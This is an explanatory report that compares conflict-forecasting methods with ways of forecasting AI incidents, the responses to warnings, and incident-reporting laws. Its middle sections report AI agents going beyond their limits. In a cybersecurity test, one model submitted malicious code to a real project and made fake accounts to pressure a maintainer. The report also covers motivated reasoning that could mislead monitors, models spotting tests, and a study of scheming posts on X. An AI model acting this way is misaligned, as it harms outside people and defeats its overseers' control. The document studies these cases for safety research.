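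| Country-level benchmark | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 | CRPS, 2022 | CRPS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| Last observed month continues | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
| Conflictology | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Random past months from any country | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

How good a model looks depends heavily on the baseline. The benchmark that assumed the last month would continue performed very badly in 2023, probably because it started from October 2022, near the deadliest point of the war in Tigray, and a ceasefire followed in November. A team that compared its model only with this benchmark could have claimed a large improvement that year by forecasting no deaths anywhere. Conflictology had the best average, but in 2022 even the forecast that treated all countries alike beat it.

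Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), a team from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, published detailed results for grid squares in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. They tested their models on the six past years, and their main model beat every benchmark on the CRPS in every year. Its margin over the best benchmark was about 10 percent in 2018 and 4 percent in 2023, but only 0.3 percent in 2022.

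Those margins are small partly because almost any forecast is right about the many squares without deaths. Mittermaier and colleagues ran a simulation and concluded that small differences in the score probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. When they compared the forecasts only for countries and years with some violence, their models clearly beat the benchmarks. But like other systems, the models were better at locating violence than at timing it. In one square of Cameroon near the Nigerian border, the main model gave less than a 1 percent chance of any deaths in months when many people died.

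Raw scores are also a poor measure of whether a model is improving. The main model's yearly CRPS had a correlation of 0.99998 with the number of deaths. The score was eleven times worse in 2022 than in 2019, mainly because far more people died. Only a comparison with other forecasts for the same year could show whether the model had become less useful.

### Results for the real future

In February 2025, PRIO published interim standings for the second competition, based on several months of real outcomes. Conflictology ranked first overall for both countries and grid squares, ahead of all 24 entries. A model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius, which treats a country as moving between states such as peace and war, was close behind at the country level. The Munich team's models came next for grid squares.

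This sobering result was only an interim one. Conflictology is also harder to beat than the benchmarks the teams knew about at the start. The organisers added it later, at the scoring committee's suggestion, although the Karlsruhe team had already entered a model based on the same idea. Mittermaier and colleagues report that by the end of the competition their models ranked first among all the entries for grid squares. That ranking compares the entries only with each other, so it does not show whether these models eventually beat conflictology.

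PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the second competition closed in 2025 and that its scores are on a public leaderboard. VIEWS is now a technical partner in a similar challenge run by Canada's defence department and armed forces. Entrants must forecast conflict deaths and supply machine-generated explanations of their forecasts.

Fewer public results are available for VIEWS's own yearly forecasts. PRIO (2025) says that the system identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Ten countries chosen at random would usually include at most one. But wars tend to last for years, so a list copied from the previous year might do just as well, and PRIO gives no figure for such a list. The system's death-toll forecasts for 2026 can be tested more strictly once the year is over. PRIO also says that its forecasts tend to err on the conservative side. If that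 tendency persists, it is a calibration error that users could partly correct.

The forecasts can also be too high in particular places. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with another model, ShapeFinder, along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares and ShapeFinder in eight, but only seven squares had that many. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. An aid organisation that prepared for all 19 squares would have wasted effort in at least 12. This is a single example from a paper promoting ShapeFinder, so it can't be used to estimate how often VIEWS forecasts are too high.

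New models regularly appear with better results on past data. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) report that DynAttn was substantially more accurate than several other methods, including VIEWS, for forecasts from one month to a year ahead. For each forecast, they used only information available at the time, which prevents an obvious kind of leakage. But they already knew the outcomes when they published, whereas VIEWS had made its forecasts beforehand. Given the results of the two competitions, it would be sensible to see how DynAttn performs on future months before preferring it to VIEWS.

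### Three test years for AI incidents

The hackathon team that projected a 6- to 11-fold rise in the AIID's yearly count by 2030 tested its method by using earlier years to forecast 2022 to 2024 and comparing the results with a baseline that extended the recent average. The model did not beat this baseline in every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The team considers the trade-off worthwhile because a forecast of acceleration is most useful when things are changing quickly.

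The argument has some merit, but the baseline was easy to beat while incidents were rising quickly. If incidents grew by 50 percent a year to reach 233 in 2024, there would have been about 104 in 2022 and 155 in 2023. Their average, about 130, is far too low as a forecast for 2024. Almost any model that allowed for growth would have done better. A fairer baseline would assume that the count grows as fast as it did the year before, and the projection might not have beaten that.

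Three years are also too few to rule out luck. A model no better than its baseline, with an even chance of beating it each year, would win at least two years out of three half the time, and all three 12.5 percent of the time. It would win five years in a row about 3 percent of the time, but even five wins might not be enough to rule out luck, because the years are not independent. A model that assumes rapid growth will tend to win throughout a boom and lose throughout a slowdown.

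The same difficulty applies to the projection's 90 percent range. A correct range would contain all three test results 73 percent of the time. A range so narrow that it contained the true count only 70 percent of the time would still contain all three results 34 percent of the time. Three years of results are too few to confirm that a model is good, though they can expose a very bad one, for example if every result falls far outside its range.

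Information from the test years probably leaked into the model as well. The team put a trend break at 2021 because it had seen that incidents rose faster from then on. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had only one year of faster growth and might reasonably have treated it as a blip. The team also used the model's errors for 2022 to 2024 to adjust the forecast range and the rate at which counts could grow. This was a sensible way to prepare a forecast for 2030, but those three years can no longer serve as an independent test of the adjusted model.

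The database can leak information too, because its editors keep adding old incidents. A team that downloads the database today and deletes everything dated after 2021 will still have incidents from 2021 that nobody had entered by the end of that year. Its model will then have more complete data than any forecaster had at the time.

The 2026 incident count will soon provide a better test of the projection. If growth is steady, the projection implies that the AIID will record between 43 and 62 percent more incidents for 2026 than for 2025. The result will depend on when the incidents are counted, because some are added late.

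### A minimum test for AI forecasts

The conflict competitions suggest a minimum standard for anyone who wants to forecast AI incidents:

- Forecasters register their forecasts publicly before the period begins, with probabilities and the exact rule for scoring them.
- They score a no-change baseline by the same rule, preferably along with one that continues the recent trend.
- They keep a frozen, dated copy of the data they used, and fix in advance the date on which they will count the outcomes.
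- They publish all the scores, including those of models they later abandon.

Registration should cover the scoring rule because the choice of rule can decide the winner. In the first VIEWS competition, the organisers revised their new score for the direction of change after discussions with the participants. The revision was justified because the original version handled zeros badly, and the organisers published results for both versions. But a team testing its own model could easily be tempted to make such a change only when it improved the model's results.

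To apply this standard to the AIID in 2027, a team could forecast the monthly number of incidents in each of MIT's seven risk domains before the year began. In both the training data and the 2027 results, it would count only incidents that editors had added within 90 days of the end of the month. This rule would exclude late additions from both, so they would distort the comparison less.

This design would produce 84 results a year instead of one. At the recent pace of about 50 additions a month, each domain would average around seven incidents a month, so fewer monthly counts would be zero than in conflict data. The 84 results would still not be independent, because one editor's search of a country's press could raise several monthly counts at once.

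The conflictology baseline would be easy to adapt to AI incidents. For each domain, it would use the last 12 monthly incident counts as the forecast range for every future month. If those counts varied from 3 to 12, the forecast for each month of 2027 would be 3 to 12. Since AI incidents have been growing, the team should also try a version that scales up the old counts by the previous year's growth. A complicated model that could not beat either version would not be worth using.

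Even a clear win would show only that the team could forecast what the AIID records. To test whether it could forecast harm, the team would need data that do not depend on editors or the news, such as the federal crash reports on autonomous vehicles. It could forecast each company's injuries per million miles and compare that with the company's rate in the previous year. Some good forecasts would still look like false alarms, because a company might heed a warning and fix the fault in time.

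The expert panels that Abraham and colleagues propose should take the same test. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent prediction records, did much better than educated members of the public. But individually, they failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

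## Warning of harms that have no precedent

Conflictology, the simple benchmark that led the interim standings of the second VIEWS competition, uses only a country's last 12 monthly death tolls. It did well overall because violence usually happens where it happened before. But if nobody died in the past year, it gives no chance of deaths next month, even if troops are gathering in the capital, so it cannot forecast a first outbreak.

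Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how the risk of new violence changes with the time since the last violence. They used Uppsala's records for about 190 countries and counted an outbreak whenever a month with at least one conflict death followed a month with none. The monthly risk of an outbreak is close to 40 percent just after violence stops, about 0.5 percent after two years, and about 0.2 percent after ten years. Almost 90 percent of the outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence.

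A forecaster can therefore score well by listing countries where fighting has just stopped, but policymakers already know those countries are dangerous. Mueller and Rauh's "hard problem" is to forecast outbreaks in countries that have had no conflict deaths for ten years. Preventing such an outbreak may be especially valuable, because it could keep the country out of a long cycle of violence.

### Forecasting first outbreaks from the news

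Mueller and Rauh collected more than four million articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Economist and two news aggregators. They linked an article to a country if the name of the country or its capital appeared in the headline or opening paragraph.

They then used a topic model, which treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to appear together. The software found the topics without instructions about war, and the researchers named them afterwards. Words such as "kill" and "terrorist" have a lot of weight in the "terror" topic, as do "export" and "tariff" in the "trade" topic. An article about a bombing at a port might be 60 percent terror and 40 percent trade. Mueller and Rauh used no more than 30 topics because a larger number might have produced topics about particular wars, which would be little help in forecasting others.

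For each country and month, the forecasting model received each topic's share of the news, a running total of those shares that gave less weight to older months, and the amount of text. It also received the time since the last conflict death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. The model was a random forest, which averaged the results of 400 decision trees. A tree might first split countries by how recently they had violence, then split the peaceful ones by how much of their news was about terrorism.

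The researchers retrained the model every month and tested it on the following month, from February 2005 to August 2020. They measured accuracy by the AUC, on which random guessing scores 50 percent.

| Information used | AUC, all outbreaks | AUC, no deaths for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 92% | 53% |
| News topics | 84% | 79% |
| Both | 92% | 79% |

In the hard cases, past violence predicted outbreaks little better than chance, while the topics alone still worked fairly well, scoring 79 percent. That score is uncertain because there were few such outbreaks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 72 to 86 percent. A version that forecast a year ahead scored 73 percent in the hard cases.

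Terror news was almost twice as common before a hard outbreak as in other months, but some of the useful signals had little to do with violence. News about the economy, trade and transport was less common before these outbreaks, and a list of alarming keywords would have missed that decline.

An AUC of 79 percent still allows many false alarms when outbreaks are so rare. A model with that score might flag 72 percent of the months before a first outbreak and 28 percent of all other months. Over 10,000 country-months, each with a 0.2 percent risk of a first outbreak, it would give about 14 correct warnings and 2,800 false ones.

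Mueller and Rauh therefore asked how high the risk must be before prevention is worth its cost. They assumed that an outbreak costs $100 billion and a month of prevention costs $1 billion and works a quarter of the time. Prevention is then worth its cost if the risk × 0.25 × $100 billion is more than $1 billion, so the risk must be above 4 percent. Their own calculation, which used the model's past errors, gave a threshold of 4.7 percent. If prevention worked only 5 percent of the time, the threshold would rise to about 20 percent, a hundred times the usual risk in a country that has had ten years of peace.

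The model's warnings for individual countries were mixed. It gave no warning before the violence in Belarus in August 2020. It flagged Lesotho around an apparent coup attempt in 2014, but Uppsala recorded no conflict deaths there. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the predicted risk stayed above the 4.7 percent threshold for a long time before violence began. Those warnings would have come too early for an evacuation but might have been useful for prevention.

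### What a count of zero can prove

The outbreak in Belarus was the first there for many years, but the model could learn from outbreaks elsewhere. AI incident databases could help in the same way when a known harm reaches a new place, such as a bank that has never had a customer defrauded with a cloned voice. They would help much less with a kind of harm that has not happened anywhere. If no AI agent has ever shut down a city's power supply, the database contains no earlier cases for a model to learn from, and a trend line fitted to the number of past cases will stay at zero.

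A record without any cases does set a limit on how common the harm can be, if we know how many chances it had to occur. If each trial has a probability p of causing the harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 trials without the harm, the upper bound on its rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times, that result is compatible with 300 cases. A developer would need three million trials without a case to bring the bound down to one in a million.

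The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, five times each, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The model never tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. If all 500 trials were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such attempts would be 0.6 percent. If the five repeats of each exercise always had the same result, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and the bound would be 3 percent.

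Neither figure would have been a reliable basis for predicting the next model's behavior. In the same exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver harmful code in 7 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Countries change too, but usually not this fast. Whenever a developer replaces a model, the count of trials has to start again, unless there is good evidence that the old and new models behave alike.

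### Near misses, hazards and test results

If severe harms are too rare to count, analysts can look for precursors, which are more common events that might lead to them. The expected number of harms is the number of precursors multiplied by the chance that each one leads to harm. For example, if agents make 300 unauthorised changes to company systems in a year and 1 percent of them cause serious damage, there will be about three serious cases. The 300 changes would be easier to track than the three cases, but they would be a reliable guide to harm only if the 1 percent stays fairly stable.

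Near misses are the most direct precursors, because something has already gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries routinely collect them, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. Some new laws cover a few kinds of event before harm occurs, but the public still learns of most near misses only if a company or user chooses to disclose them.

A useful near-miss report also needs more detail than a news article usually provides. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping an agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools it used. Suppose an agent sends a customer's data to a stranger after opening a malicious web page. The developer may have failed to screen incoming text, the company may have given the agent access to data it did not need, or the agent may have misunderstood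 its task. Each cause would need a different fix, and a public report might not distinguish between them.

The hazards in the OECD's AIM are a poor basis for early warning, because many of them are official warnings, forecasts or rumours. AIM would be more useful if it separated hazards in which an AI system did something from those in which someone only expressed concern.

Test results are easier to compare because testers know how many times they ran each test. Testers can also run the tests before a model's release. The main weakness of tests is that a model may behave differently in them than in real use, especially if it recognises that it is being tested.

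### Searching public posts for scheming

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for precursors in real use. The researchers searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not intend. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disregarding an instruction.

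Their software collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. It then filtered them in several steps:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a quick language-model check kept | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
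| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The scoring model was meant to give low scores to jokes, promotional posts and ordinary errors. On 52 test posts, the weighted kappa between its scores and the consensus of two experts was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two experts.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the quick check rose only 1.7-fold, and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI on X seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic cases, and most of the harm was minor or easy to repair.

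The researchers are cautious about the trend because several companies released more capable agents during those months, and more people may have started using them or posting good evidence when something went wrong. The researchers also had no count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. If agent use had tripled, for example, incidents per use would have risen only about 1.6-fold, even if people's posting habits had stayed the same.

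They also list several biases in their sample. Many X users are technology professionals, who are more likely to use coding agents than, say, a hospital's AI system. Employees may be unable to share transcripts from work, and other users may not recognise the behaviour. Some screenshots could be fake, and a model that deletes the wrong file may simply have misunderstood the request.

The count also depends on the scoring threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score, and only 30 scored 7 or more. A slightly stricter scoring model would have excluded most of the incidents. A useful check would be whether the increase also appears among the 182 incidents that scored at least 6.

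### Replaying the July 2026 incident

AISI had a near miss of its own in July 2026, while testing whether AI agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI's technical paper, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, reports that the agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two challenges. AISI knew of no real harm.

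Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

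These counts are very weak evidence about the risk of future harm. Even if the 19 instances were independent, the absence of harm would show only that the chance of harm in each was probably below about 15 percent. The counts also do not explain why the model acted as it did. During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as part of the exercise, so a reader might reasonably conclude that it had just misunderstood the situation.

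In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, along with the technical study by Järviniemi and colleagues that tested that explanation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced its misleading descriptions with neutral ones, and added as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

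Mythos 5 continued the attack in all of these runs, even with 16 clarifications. When the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Missing information therefore cannot fully explain its behavior, and a developer who only described the situation more clearly would probably not have solved the problem.

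Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used a kind of "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was not, and these always favoured continuing the task. For example, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be part of it. Such reasoning could also hide a precursor from a monitoring system that relies on the model's explanation of its actions.

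They then used the 100 simulated exercises to find out whether other models would behave similarly.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
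| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but the last column suggests their results mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack seemed too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this could partly explain the higher rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but they analysed all the models together, so they had not predicted the increase.

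The low rates of Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because these models considered whether they were in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may have become safer, or better at recognising tests. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate may be a poor estimate of what it would do on the real internet.

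### Do precursors predict harm?

The case for monitoring precursors is that nothing else provides evidence about a severe new harm before the first case. An analyst who waits for a harm to appear in AIID is too late to warn its first victims. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that a rise in less serious behaviour, such as ignoring instructions, could give advance notice of worse incidents, much as near-miss reports do in aviation.

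But nobody has yet shown which AI precursors predict harm, and conflict research gives a good reason not to rely on plausibility alone. Changes in commodity prices are central to recent research on the causes of war, but when Mueller and Rauh added the prices of 60 commodities to their model, the forecasts did not consistently improve. They could find this out because they had 2,112 outbreaks to test against, whereas there may be no cases of the most severe AI harms.

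Successful prevention complicates the problem further. If companies investigate every near miss and fix the cause, those that report the most near misses could have the fewest accidents. Someone who simply compared the two counts might then conclude that near misses make companies safer.

Researchers could start with harms that are common enough to study, such as agents destroying their users' data. Suppose 1,000 companies use coding agents, and their software logs every attempt to delete files without permission, including attempts that a safeguard blocks. In the first three months, 200 companies have a high rate of blocked attempts per task. In the next three months, 10 of those 200 companies (5 percent) lose important data, compared with 8 of the other 800 (1 percent). A high rate of blocked attempts would then be a useful warning sign, although 8 of the 18 losses happened at companies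 without one.

For this test, researchers would need:

- a definition of the precursor that they fix before looking at the results;
- the number of tasks each company's agents carried out;
- records from companies with no near misses and no losses;
- a measure of data loss that does not depend on who reports near misses, such as an audit of every company;
- the dates of any changes to the model or its safeguards.

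Much of this information exists only in private logs. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts suggests that developers could count some precursors on a large scale, but they would also need to share how many tasks they searched and what happened afterwards.

A precursor that predicts lost files might not predict an attack on a power grid. Researchers could have more confidence in the precursor if it also predicted several other harms of increasing severity. They could check AISI's exercises in a similar way, by comparing each model's rate in the exercises with how often the same model takes comparable actions in real use. If models with high rates in the exercises also took such actions more often after release, a high rate for a new model would be a reason to delay its release.

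## From a warning to a government's response

Safety tests that find a high rate of dangerous behaviour protect people only if someone with authority acts on the results, for example by delaying the model's release. Conflict forecasts have the same limitation. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) reports that specialists agree that early warning is important for preventing crises. Yet governments have often done little after receiving warnings, a failure that researchers call the warning-response gap.

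When governments fail to prevent a conflict, the usual explanation is that officials had plenty of good warnings but lacked the political will to act. Meyer, De Franco and Otto tested this by studying the warnings that the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe received about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), they concluded that how persuasive a warning is depends on factors including the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the warner and the recipient.

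### Rwanda in January 1994

On 11 January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, sent a cable to UN headquarters in New York. An informant who trained militiamen had told the peacekeepers about hidden weapons and an order to register all Tutsi in the capital, Kigali. The informant suspected the purpose was to exterminate them, and said the militiamen could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes.

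Dallaire planned to seize the weapons within 36 hours. Headquarters considered this beyond the peacekeepers' mandate and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president instead. The genocide began twelve weeks later and killed at least half a million people.

The cable had most of the parts of an early warning. It described a specific harm in a specific place, reached people who could act, and proposed a response. But it gave no date or probability, and Dallaire said he had doubts about the informant's motives and could not rule out a trap. Acting early was also risky. Three months before, 18 American soldiers had died in a raid in Somalia, and a raid in Kigali could have gone wrong too.

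*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter of Meyer and colleagues' book, disputes the use of Rwanda as the standard example of a clear warning that governments ignored. Most of the sources that later writers cited as warnings contained only indications, which are facts that might point to a coming massacre, without the claim that a massacre was likely. The chapter attributes the writers' mistake partly to hindsight, because readers who know about the genocide can easily see it coming in reports that were ambiguous at the time.

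Dallaire's cable is harder to dismiss than most of those sources, but nobody can judge how much weight it deserved by studying Rwanda alone. Researchers would need to collect all the cables in which peacekeepers reported a planned massacre, including those that no massacre followed. If massacres followed 3 out of 30 such cables, the risk would be 10 percent. That might well justify a raid, even though nine in ten raids would be unnecessary.

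### When a clear warning is not enough

Meyer's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) advises experts to spell out the consequences they expect and recommend something officials can do. This should make warnings less vague, but a government may not respond adequately even to a clear one. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies identified the likely invasion, its timing and several ways it might unfold. They declassified much of this, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* counts the warning as a success but argues that the policy response did not match it. It is hard to know whether any response acceptable to Western governments could have stopped the invasion.

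Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, attribute governments' failure to act on warnings partly to unclear triggers and ambiguous mandates. If nobody has decided beforehand what level of risk requires action, or whose job it is to act, officials have to argue about it each time. They are usually busy with current crises and ask for more data before taking on a possible one. By the time the data are convincing, much of the lead time has gone. False alarms give officials another reason to wait. Even when a model classifies 80 percent of countries correctly, more than nine in ten of its warnings can be wrong.

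It is hard for any one official to point to the savings from prevention, even when the estimated return is high. Monnier and colleagues cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that estimated a return of $26 to $75 on each dollar spent on prevention in countries that had not yet experienced conflict. Suppose a foreign ministry spends $10 million on mediation in each of 20 countries, and each has a 5 percent chance of war. Even if mediation always works, 19 of the 20 countries would probably have stayed peaceful anyway. The $200 million appears in this year's budget, but the minister cannot say which country it saved from war.

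### The EU's yearly cycle

The European Union has tried to make these decisions part of a routine. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024), a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, describes a system that the EU has run since 2012 and updated in 2023.

The EU's early-warning process starts with the Global Conflict Risk Index, a statistical model that ranks countries by their risk of violent conflict over the next one to four years. The model uses public data on democracy, repression, inequality, infant mortality, corruption and past conflict. Countries already at war, such as Yemen, rank highest. The index cannot reflect very recent events, such as a new military alliance, so officials add assessments from the EU's intelligence centre and from regional experts. They also scan for political and security developments that could cause instability within six months.

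Senior managers from the EU's diplomatic service and the European Commission then decide which countries to prioritise. They consider the EU's interests, how much influence it has and what others are already doing. According to Bressan, they choose ten countries from a list of 20, though a diagram in the same brief shows 20 priorities with room for five more. They tell the member states which countries they chose.

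For each chosen country, experts from across the EU's institutions analyse the risks and options together. They consult others, may visit the country, and write an action plan, which might include mediation, development aid or other economic help. EU staff carry out and monitor the plan for two years, and the EU's heads of mission write a final report.

Bressan thinks that much of this works well. A forecast several years ahead suits slow remedies such as education and job programmes. The regular cycle also gets officials to think about countries that are not in the headlines. The model's developers chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer conflicts, which makes sense because experts check the list before anyone spends much money. The developers are also working on a six-month model that forecasts for administrative regions instead of grid squares, because diplomats find regions easier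 to use.

The system's main weakness is in what follows the analysis. EU delegations have to report what they did, but they usually get no extra money and are not required to follow the recommendations. Most of what the EU and its member states label as prevention funding goes to managing crises that have already begun. Bressan reports that spending in Georgia did not respond to specific outside warnings before the 2008 war, and that the EU made no serious preventive effort in Mali before its 2012 crisis or in Burkina Faso before 2015. Burkina Faso is the fairest of these tests because the system did not exist before Georgia's war and began only in the year of Mali's crisis.

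Even that test relies on public warnings from outside the EU, because the EU keeps its own list of priorities secret. Secrecy may make it easier to work with a government that would resent being on the list, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether funding follows the EU's own warnings.

Bressan recommends copying humanitarian agencies, which agree on actions and set aside money before a disaster. Once a flood forecast passes a certain level, for example, the agency can release the money without a new debate. Conflict prevention would need a version with longer lead times. Bressan also wants analysts to give their judgements as percentages so that the EU can check how accurate those judgements were. Officials may need to act on a 10 percent risk of war, so they need to know more than whether war is more likely than not, which some analysts who object to percentages say is the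 only threshold that matters.

### What became of the American systems

Much less is publicly documented about how American officials used the forecasts of the Political Instability Task Force and ICEWS. DARPA's benchmarks for ICEWS measured how good the forecasts were, but not whether a commander changed a plan. *Estimating State Instability*, an article in the CIA's journal, did not credit quantitative methods with helping to develop policies.

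In 2023, almost three decades after the task force began, its POLECAT dataset replaced ICEWS's public event records. POLECAT took over iDATA's function of recording events, but not iCAST's function of forecasting crises.

### When a warning prevents the event

If officials do respond, they make the forecast harder to score. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 50 countries a 20 percent chance of war if nobody acts. Without action, about ten wars should follow. If governments act in all 50 countries and prevent half of the wars, there will be only about five, and the forecaster will seem to have overstated the risk by a factor of two.

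Lowering the forecasts to match the outcomes would be a mistake. If the forecaster cut each estimate to 10 percent, governments might decide the risk was too low to act on, and there would be ten wars again.

Comparing the countries that received help with those that didn't can also mislead. Suppose half the 50 countries have a 30 percent risk and the other half have a 10 percent risk. Governments help only the first group and cut its risk to 15 percent. That group will still have more wars than the second, so a careless analyst could conclude that the help did harm.

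Forecasters can publish two probabilities of conflict, such as 20 percent if nothing changes and 10 percent if mediators are sent, and record what governments then do. Forecasters still cannot observe both outcomes in one country. If money is available to help only half of a group of similar countries, choosing that half by lottery would allow a fair comparison, but governments are unlikely to choose this way.

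Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. This allows for partial success, as when a warning leads to a limited response that reduces the damage. A simple count of hits and false alarms would treat that case as a failure to prevent the event. But forecasters should not get credit for every crisis they warned of that does not happen, since many would not have happened even without the warning.

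### Who receives AI incident reports

People read most AI incident databases, but no official has a duty to respond to them. A few new laws require companies to report some incidents to a public authority.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
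| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Both EU articles apply to a "serious incident", defined as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This resembles the OECD's definition of an incident, but it sets a higher threshold for several harms and has no equivalent of the OECD's "hazard" category.

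Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It may therefore be some time before harm to a hospital patient from an AI system leads to a report under Article 73.

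California's law has been in force since January 2026. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them or changes to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
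- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's but has a shorter deadline.

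The first three of California's four kinds of incident require actual harm, so the law does little to collect near misses. Companies also have to judge for themselves whether an event qualifies, and a single company may use more than one standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, notes that OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

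Reports to these authorities will add little to public databases. California exempts individual reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, its emergency office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined figures. An incident in February 2027 might therefore not be counted in public data until 2028, and readers could not tell which company or model it involved. In the EU, national authorities must notify the Commission about serious incidents, but the AI Act does not require anyone to publish the reports.

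None of these laws requires the EU, California and New York to pool the reports they receive. If a developer reported the same event to all three, an analyst who added their totals would count it three times. McGregor also points out that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports on a large scale does not yet exist.

### Starting with security incidents

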